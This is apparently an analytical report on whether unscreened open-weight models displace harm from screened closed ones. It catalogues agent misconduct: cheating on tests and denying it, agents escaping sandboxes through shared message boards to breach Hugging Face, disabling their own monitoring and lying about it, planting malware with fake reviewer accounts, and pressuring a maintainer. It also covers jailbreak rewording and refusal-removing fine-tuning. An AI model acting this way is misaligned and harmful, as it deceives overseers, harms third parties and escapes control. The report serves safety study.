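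The best open-weight model cheated about 20 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but less often than the worst of the Gemini 4 models. The two models that cheated most often were closed. The estimates are imprecise (the likely range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

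Given these results, comparing open and closed models is a poor substitute for comparing screened and unscreened ones. Suppose, with invented shares, that open-weight models do 30% of all work and cheat in 30% of their tasks. If closed models do the rest and cheat in 4% of their tasks, open-weight models account for 76% of the cheating. If the closed models cheat in half of their tasks instead, the open-weight share of the cheating falls to about 20%, even though the open-weight models have not changed.

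Screening by leading developers doesn't eliminate cheating either. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models (the most advanced of their time) on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Cheating resembles coercion more than refusal does, because models cheat without being asked. It can also hurt third parties, as in the case of the deleted file. But an agent that games a scoring system may never threaten anyone, so a cheating rate of 44% is weak evidence of how often the same model would blackmail someone. The tracker separately tests for manipulative tactics, which are closer to coercion but still much milder than threats.

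### Who refuses harmful requests

Some of the largest differences between open and closed models are in how often they refuse requests. SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used for medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish testing it.

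A model that rarely refuses can also help defenders, who need a model that will examine attack code. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A refusal test alone doesn't show whether a model helps too many attackers or refuses too many defenders.

In July, the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly evaluated Kimi K3 through its developer's service, before anyone could download it. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. This was a failure of the original model, with its safety training still intact.

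A broader pilot study gives less reason to attribute harmful answers to a model's openness. Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against extremists' use of technology, asked 27 models for help with terrorist activities and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15%, they warned about the danger but still gave the information. About a third of all answers gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary web search would provide.

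Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax's model close behind. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. When testers changed only the stated reason for a request, the models' compliance rate rose from 17% to 42%. The pilot shows that an open-weight developer can train a model to refuse as well as almost any closed one, at least until someone modifies it. It can't show that closed and open models are equally safe on average, because it included only four closed models and testers asked each question once.

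People can also get around closed models' safeguards by the way they phrase requests. FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, found hundreds of methods that worked across many kinds of harmful request on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Gray Swan's tests on biological weapons, such an attack succeeded on the first attempt 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer may close the account long before the fiftieth. But a misuser who knows how to get past a closed model's safeguards has less reason to leave it, so some of the remaining misuse will stay in the screened sector.

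In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November, attackers broke the safeguards of 24 models. Their success rates ranged from 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. None of these refusal tests measures coercion. They help predict which models misusers might choose, but provide almost no evidence about what an agent would do for an honest customer.

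### How far modification raises compliance

In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, two models deliberately modified to remove their refusals complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, but the unmodified models often complied too. Removing refusals adds the most danger when the original model refused reliably, as Falcon3 did, and very little when it refused almost nothing, as GLM-5.2 did in SaferAI's tests.

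Removing refusals can also damage a model's other abilities, and it is less certain to work on the largest models. But other researchers have cut the refusal rate of a fairly large open-weight model to about 1%, and refusal removal has worked on a trillion-parameter version of Kimi.

In a controlled experiment, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026, *It's Just a Small Weapon*) rewarded gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, for answering harmful requests in one particular disguise and penalized it for answering them in plain form. After only 60 rounds of training, it gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in that disguise, up from 8%. Its answers to plain requests barely changed, so someone who tested the modified model only with plain requests would conclude that its safeguards were intact.

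Khursheed and colleagues also tried to protect the model in advance by training it on a constitution, a set of rules that included avoiding harm and being honest, until it followed the rules well. Then they applied the same harmful training. Halfway through 120 rounds, the models trained this way answered 60% of the disguised requests harmfully, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, their rate had risen to match the original's. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts during the harmful training, the rate still reached 65%. Reminding the finished models of their rules did not restore the refusals.

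In 92% of their harmful answers, the models trained on the constitution first reasoned that the rules did not apply, in one case because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, automated monitors detected a smaller share of the cheating by models trained on the constitution. Safety training that fails to prevent bad behavior may therefore make that behavior harder to detect.

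Most people who fine-tune a model do not want to remove its safeguards, but they may weaken them by accident. Common, harmless training datasets can erode safeguards, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, so a company that adapts a well-tested model needs to test its own version again. This accidental loss does not count as displacement, because the company would have fine-tuned the model whether or not anyone had screened the original.

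### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Losing refusals is different from gaining coercive tendencies. The models that resorted to blackmail in 2025 still had their refusals, and Anthropic said they would normally turn down harmful requests. Conversely, a model that refuses nothing may work for years in an honest company's accounts department without threatening anyone.

Training that removes one kind of restraint can weaken others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the training examples showed people asking for insecure code for a computer security class, though the code was just as flawed. This suggests the models had learned from the malice implied by the original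 examples, as well as learning to write insecure code.

Betley and colleagues also found that these models behaved differently from ones that had learned to accept harmful requests. This is some of the best evidence that compliance with harmful requests and broader misconduct are separate problems. A developer could therefore make a model that complies with criminals' requests without making it hostile to everyone else.

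Later work suggests that the separation is incomplete. Khursheed and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which simple training against refusals did produce emergent misalignment. In their new experiment, rewarding gpt-oss-20b for harmful answers also made it lie more on an honesty test. Models that had first learned the constitution lied barely more than before, although by then they gave harmful answers about as often as the original model did. A model's initial character may therefore limit how far such training affects its other behavior, even when it can't preserve the model's refusals.

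The effects of learning to cheat may spread in a similar way. Faisal reports that in Anthropic research from August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. A company that fine-tunes an agent by rewarding it for passing automated tests could teach it to cheat without meaning to. According to another study that Khursheed and colleagues cite, telling a model that cheating is acceptable does not prevent the wider misalignment once the model has learned to cheat.

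Even well-meant training can have unwanted effects. Of the three versions that Khursheed and colleagues taught the constitution, two took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model on the agentic misalignment test, and the third did so about as often. None showed severe emergent misalignment. The result again suggests that a developer can't use an agent's improved answers to direct questions to predict how it will act under pressure.

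The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* leaves out loss of control, which includes agents acting against the people they work for. Its stated reason is a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has an interest in that conclusion, but the comparisons so far roughly support it for unmodified models. It is less convincing for modified models, since fine-tuning could plausibly make an agent more dangerous through emergent misalignment. A more direct test would run many versions of the same model, before and after fine-tuning or refusal removal, through the blackmail scenario and other scenarios that their training had not covered.

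### Defenses that survive modification

Some safeguards are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. Mistral, a French AI company, has released one called Shieldstral that anyone can add to an open-weight model. A malicious user can leave it out. But such a filter could still help prevent coercion, because a business has no reason to switch off a program that would stop its own agent from threatening people.

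A safeguard has to be part of the model itself to stop malicious users. Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's initial training data so that the model never acquires the knowledge. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, this has worked best for entire fields of science or engineering, and several studies have used it to reduce what models know about biological threats. One method needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

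Filtering does not seem to give lasting protection against simpler tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. It would probably do little to prevent coercion, since an agent can threaten someone without specialist knowledge. Hacking knowledge is difficult to filter out because people who defend computer systems need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

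Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model harder to alter. A related approach, unlearning, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge the model has already acquired. *Open Technical Problems* acknowledges that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make removing safeguards so expensive or tedious that fewer people do it. But that may not help for long, since one successful attacker can publish the result for everyone else.

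Research is mixed on whether a good character survives further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from their constitution and stories lasted through Anthropic's later training. Khursheed and colleagues cite one study in which models trained toward beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than comparable models, and another in which a small amount of conflicting data erased the effects of earlier alignment training. In their own experiment, a constitution slowed the harmful training about as much without the rule against harm as with it, so the rule did not cause the delay.

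These defenses may hold up better when honest businesses fine-tune a model than when criminals do. A company that fine-tunes a model for legal work isn't trying to erase its character, and training that doesn't oppose good conduct may leave most of that character intact. But a determined misuser can keep training the model until the safeguards fail.

### How good a substitute open-weight models are

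How much a misuser gains by switching also depends on what the substitute model can do. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the top open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. *Open Technical Problems* cites earlier estimates that open-weight models in general were 6 to 12 months behind. The gap may have narrowed since then, but the estimates cover different skills, so the comparison is rough.

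If an attack does harm only once it is complete, a model that is a few months behind can be a much worse substitute than that lag suggests. In the joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The weaker model is more useful to a skilled attacker, who may be able to do the missing steps by hand. Removing a model's refusals can also reduce its performance, so someone who needs a version without them may have to accept a weaker model.

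The lag matters much less for simple misuse such as fraud. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 could already falsify a startup's records in the summer of 2026, and a founder whose closed model refused could have switched to either the same day.

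## Records of AI agents acting against users or third parties

Recorded incidents come closer than laboratory tests to showing how agents behave in real work, but only those from public use can show harm moving between screened and unscreened models. Public use here means use by customers and by people who had downloaded a model. The other incidents happened in testing, which includes training, or in internal use, when a company's own staff gave agents real tasks.

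### Incidents that users posted online

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched X, formerly Twitter, for public incidents of scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend. It also counted conduct that met only half of this definition, such as openly deleting files against instructions.

The researchers collected 3.39 million posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each post mentioned AI, used words that suggested misconduct or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read those posts and their screenshots and scored the strength of each post's evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant the post clearly showed apparent misconduct and an innocent explanation was less likely. A 7 required evidence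 that would concern a skeptical expert. The researchers excluded experiments and merged posts about the same event. One agent that kept deleting a user's emails after she told it to stop accounted for 112 posts.

This left 698 separate incidents. About three quarters (516) scored 5, just meeting the threshold, while 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. On a sample of 52 posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly more closely than the experts agreed with each other. This suggests the scoring was reasonably consistent, but a convincing fake screenshot could have fooled both the experts and the model.

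The first month had 65 incidents and the last had 319, almost five times as many. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about misbehaving AI can't explain all of the increase. But many more people may have been using agents by the last month. Several new coding models came out during that period, and so did OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running AI agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no measure of how much agents were used. If agents did five times as much work in the last month as in the first, the number of incidents per hour of work did not rise.

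Claude Opus 4.6 also recorded the model and company for each post, but the study does not publish totals by developer. A table in the study describes 26 different examples, 14 of which name a model. Thirteen of these involve closed models, with six involving Google's Gemini, four Claude, two OpenAI models and one Grok. The other involves Kimi, from the open-weight developer Moonshot. A user had asked a Kimi agent to start a copy of Claude Opus. The agent failed, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours.

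The researchers chose the 14 examples to illustrate kinds of behavior, so the fact that 13 involved closed models doesn't show that closed models cause that share of incidents. Closed models may also have had more users on X. The search terms included DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama but not Kimi or GLM, so the study could have missed posts that named either of the last two without using a more general term such as "AI".

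Most of the harm was minor or easy to repair. In one exception, Claude Code deleted a live system that held two and a half years of students' work. Inside Amazon, the coding tool Kiro deleted and rebuilt a computing environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that agents may have caused the worst damage by misunderstanding instructions, with no hidden goal.

### The agent that shamed a maintainer

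The incident that scored 8 is also one of the clearest public cases of an agent putting pressure on a person. In February 2026 an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Anthropic describes the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

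The agent's owner later published its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape an agent's behavior. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the prompt was not explicitly designed to produce such an attack, and they think misalignment is a better explanation than malicious instructions. However, only the owner could know whether the published prompt was complete.

The study calls the agent an OpenClaw bot and does not name the model behind it. OpenClaw is open-source, but people can connect it to closed or open-weight models, so the case cannot count as evidence about either kind. Even if the model were known, it might be unclear whether it belonged to the screened sector, because its developer may never have tested it with instructions like the owner's and permission to publish whatever it wrote.

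### The British cyber test

In July 2026, agents pressured another software maintainer, this time during a government test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well agents could break into simulated company networks. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organizations.

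| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* reports that Mythos 5 searched the public internet for terms from the fictional scenario and happened to find a real project by two developers unconnected to the test. It decided to add malware to their code, expecting the simulated network to download the next version. It hid the malware in what looked like an ordinary bug fix and submitted the fix under a false identity.

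Another GitHub user recognized the danger and warned the maintainer. The agent denied the danger, then used a second fake account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found the code safe. It timed the two accounts' comments to seem unrelated. It also wrote to the developers under invented names, urging them to accept the change, and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding tools that might read the discussion. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Published accounts don't mention any threats by the agent.

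AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, an error in the instructions had also put the intended target off limits. But AISI notes that in some runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to do the task properly.

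It is unclear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably real. The agent still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

AISI says the test conditions do not reflect how the public uses such models. That is true of most customers, but perhaps less so of the few organizations Anthropic has invited to use Mythos 5 for defensive security work. iTnews reports that their version also lacks the classifiers built into Claude Fable 5, a related model that is more widely available.

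AISI did not name the other five models, so outsiders can't tell whether any were open-weight or use the test to compare open and closed models. The five averaged only about nine runs each, and a model with nine clean runs could still misbehave in up to 28% of runs (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A weaker model might also have clean runs only because it can't carry out a long attack.

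### The Hugging Face breach

Unlike AISI's agents, which already had internet access, OpenAI's agents had to break out to get it. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to training runs in May. OpenAI had cut the agents in those runs off from the internet but let them install software through an internal service called Artifactory. The agents discovered that they could leave one another messages on the service and make it send requests to the internet for them.

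In early July, so many agents were using Artifactory that it broke down. OpenAI's security team blocked some of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The team did not know what the messages were for, and testing resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and internet access again. Two days later, one of them found working Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally exposed online. Others then used previously unknown software flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and soon had administrator control over several groups of servers.

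The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the hidden text they needed, but they kept attacking because they wrongly believed the scoring system also checked how they had obtained it.

Some agents saw what was happening and refused to take part. One stopped because the attack went beyond its task, then continued when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. It treated that message as authorization, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

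An unreleased research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI said the breach had not affected its own customers' data or products. This was a testing incident, although the victim was a real company.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with the safety organization Redwood Research. METR (2026) warns that the data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

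### What the missing safeguards could have done

OpenAI ran these tests without many of the safeguards it gives to customers. It later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. A separate system that reviews agents' actions would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

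This is good evidence that production safeguards would have made the breach much less likely, but OpenAI does not say they would have prevented it. An alert helps only if someone acts on it. One internal team saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI has since told staff to pause any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

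When Anthropic ran new monitors on its own incidents, those that read the model's reasoning missed the worst case because they too accepted its claim to be in a simulation. Filters that block dangerous actions did better.

Most of these safeguards are separate from the model. A company that downloads an open-weight model gets none of them unless it adds its own. A test without safeguards is therefore closer to ordinary use of an open-weight model than to ordinary use of ChatGPT. The resemblance is only partial, because OpenAI and AISI both asked their agents to hack something, which few companies ask of an office agent. But OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon, and their users will then need to add their own safeguards.

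### OpenAI's other cases

According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks. It said it had not disclosed them because they resembled incidents it had already described, and it conceded that it should set standards for when to report such events.

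The agents also used other websites as message boards. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* cites a Reuters report of ten more sites and describes the activity as closer to spam than hacking. The agents did this during an evaluation, against their instructions. Fortune (2026) counted 12 additional sites. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested one news page tens of thousands of times and in the process wrote a user's access key into a public log.

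By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The timing is weak evidence that the breach, like the message boards, arose in training or testing.

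On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases that appear to involve internal use. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Internal incidents like these matter because the agents were doing real work with real access to the company's systems.

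### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In a third, an unreleased research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped only after identifying the accounts as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 caused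 the fourth incident, in January 2026.

Anthropic first described these events mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior until that evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

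Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not predict misconduct this serious. A model can therefore pass a careful screen and still have a dangerous tendency that appears only in unusual situations. The company says the classifiers it ships with Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and it considers such behavior unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Both points concern normal use of its products, so they offer little reassurance about stolen models or versions without classifiers.

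Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The company missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of tests with internet access. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious as the four. Few other organizations could run a search this large, and nobody could do it for every copy of an open-weight model, because the transcripts are stored on the machines of everyone who runs one.

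### METR's catalogue

By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 incidents from several companies in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's clear intentions. METR scores how far each agent went beyond its task and how much it did to conceal this. Twenty-five cases involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs.

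| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 |

METR's own 18 cases are testing incidents, which it selected as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. It believes that most of the 24 cases from Anthropic and OpenAI arose in real use. But companies normally publish a system card when they release the model, so much of that use probably counts as internal, even though the agents were doing real work.

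Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's documents, including 13 about Claude Mythos Preview. METR included every incident it found described in enough detail in public documents, so companies that publish more contribute more cases, and the count does not show that Anthropic's models behave worse than others. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

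Google's Gemini is the model named most often in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' examples from X, yet METR's public cases include none from Google. Users had evidently seen Gemini misbehave, but METR's search of company documents had not turned up cases it could use. The choice of source therefore biases comparisons between closed models, as it does comparisons between closed and open ones.

### Why closed models dominate the records

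Most of the detailed cases come from tests of closed models, and few come from the public use that would bear on displacement.

| Record | Where it arose | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 698 incidents posted on X | Mostly public use | No breakdown; most named examples are closed |
| Matplotlib attack | Public use | Unknown |
| AISI's 19 actions | Testing | Closed |
| Hugging Face breach | Testing | Closed, mainly an unreleased model |
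| OpenAI's message boards | Testing | Closed |
| Medicare breach | Probably testing | Closed |
| OpenAI's weakened monitoring | Probably internal use | Closed |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Testing | Closed |
| METR's own 18 cases | Testing | Models that developers shared |
| METR's other 26 cases | Mostly real use, probably much of it internal | Closed in the 24 public cases |

These records would look much the same whether open-weight agents behaved better or far worse than closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic keep transcripts, pay people to study them and publish some of what they find. Someone who runs an open-weight agent may keep no logs and has no duty to tell anyone when it lies. The small number of open-weight cases is therefore very weak evidence that such agents are safe. The many closed-model cases show that models from developers that test heavily can still seriously misbehave.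 This conclusion is stronger because a few well-documented examples are enough to support it.

Victims' reports provide a partial check. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement, and outsiders documented what happened on DseWiki. A large attack by an open-weight agent could become public in the same way, but the victim might never learn which model was responsible, because no developer would have transcripts to compare. An agent that quietly deceives its own user could go unnoticed.

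Disclosure by the leading companies also remains largely voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events. OpenAI's planned reporting framework may improve its own record. If other developers do not follow, better reporting will raise OpenAI's share of known incidents even if its agents behave better.

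The records contain too few cases of coercion to estimate what share comes from unscreened models. Most incidents involved cheating, unauthorized access or lies about work. The matplotlib attack and AISI's worst run are the clearest cases of an agent pressuring a person outside its task. The model behind the first has not been identified, and the second came from a test of a closed model with its filters off.

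Screening itself also caused some of the harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked real organizations during standard safety tests before release. The displacement ratio doesn't count this harm because nobody switched models, but the harm still reduces the net benefit of screening. AISI and OpenAI are now restricting internet access and watching tests more closely, which should reduce this harm without making the tests easier to pass.

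## Records of people misusing AI

Whether misuse comes mainly from screened or unscreened models depends on the kind of harm. In cases where researchers know which AI tools terrorists used, the tools were mostly mainstream chatbots. People who make sexual images of children with AI mostly use altered open-weight image models. Cybercriminals use both closed and open-weight models, and some access the closed ones through stolen accounts or services sold under a criminal brand.

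### Terrorism

The most detailed account of an armed group using AI is a July 2026 study of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria, by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The first four run on closed models. Meta and DeepSeek had published the weights of many of their models, but the interviewees talked about accounts and paid subscriptions, so they were probably using the companies' own services rather than downloaded copies.

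Both main factions had set up AI units. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts each unit at five to 20 people. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools, so they sent questions to the unit, which asked a chatbot and sent back the answer. The former members described getting help with explosives, seized weapons, tactics and reviews of failed attacks. Islamic State operatives trained selected commanders and supplied laptops and subscriptions.

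When a chatbot refused, members reworded the request (for example, by saying it was for a film), asked their outside trainers for help, or changed accounts. ASIS reports that they also tried other AI tools until one answered. This mostly moves misuse from one well-known service to another, so it would hardly affect the displacement ratio. But it means one company's refusals may achieve little while its competitors' are weaker.

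The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks, and HSToday notes that it does not claim AI enabled any attack that would not otherwise have happened. Repeated interviews can reveal inconsistencies, but the study had only 27 interviewees, who were recalling events from an insurgency they had left. They included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. Open-weight models were weaker then, and AI companies say they have greatly improved their safeguards since.

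More recent tests cast some doubt on that improvement. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites this as evidence that the danger continues. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that in October, three in five of the more than 130 models in Tech Against Terrorism's updated benchmark failed.

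If terrorists can still get what they want from a mainstream chatbot, they have little reason to install an altered model. The small number of known cases with open-weight models may partly reflect weak screening of closed models. More misuse could shift to open-weight models if closed models' safeguards became much harder to get around. Tech Against Terrorism expects altered models to appeal to terrorists because they are cheap and simple to use, and because nobody can log the conversations or close the account. That is plausible, but people in a camp in rural Nigeria may find a phone and a subscription easier to manage than a computer that can run a large model.

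Tech Against Terrorism also tracks real cases. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organization, summarizes the tracker as covering more than 30 public cases in which AI gave operational help, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker includes mass violence without a terrorist motive. The link to these deaths doesn't establish that AI help caused them, because an attacker may have asked a chatbot for information that was easy to find elsewhere, or may have been able to carry out the attack without it.

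The published totals do not divide the 11 tools into open and closed models. Such a breakdown would probably overrepresent closed models because their developers keep records, as with agents' misconduct. The tracker also depends on cases becoming public, often through an arrest or trial months after the conduct. It would miss attacks by Boko Haram's AI units unless someone had publicly linked a chatbot to a particular attack.

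Some cases involve help that a safety test might never catch. A 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT, DW reports. A request to improve an angry essay may look harmless unless the user reveals what it is for. Researchers writing in Small Wars Journal keep a separate database of plots and attacks from 2025, and they see more attackers turning to "freely available AI products". That phrase doesn't necessarily mean open-weight models, since closed chatbots also have free versions.

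In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, Stephen Casper, Juelich and colleagues study how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack. Including distributors makes sense because a website can host a version of a well-tested model without its safeguards. But even correct predictions about one attack would be weak evidence of where most misuse occurs, since a rare catastrophe could come from an open-weight model while nearly all everyday misuse involved closed ones, or the reverse.

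### Extortion and other cybercrime

The best-documented case of AI-aided extortion involved a closed model. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped decide what to steal, examined the victims' finances to set the ransoms, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

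This was misuse because the criminal had asked for the threats. A test of whether an agent blackmails people on its own initiative would not have detected it. The relevant safeguards are the model's refusals, which had failed, and the company's monitoring of accounts.

Anthropic reported a larger operation in November 2025. A group it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. The group split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company. Like Boko Haram's AI units, these hackers found it easier to deceive a screened model than to replace it. They may also have needed the stronger model, since Claude carried out most of the steps with little human help.

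Hackers have also used open-weight models in real attacks. Google's threat report of November 2025 describes PromptSteal, a program that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine. The program sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face's hosting service. The model returned commands for collecting information and copying documents, which the program then ran. A closed model would probably have written the same commands, because a system administrator might ask for them for ordinary work. The hackers' choice of an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence that refusals had driven them away from closed ones.

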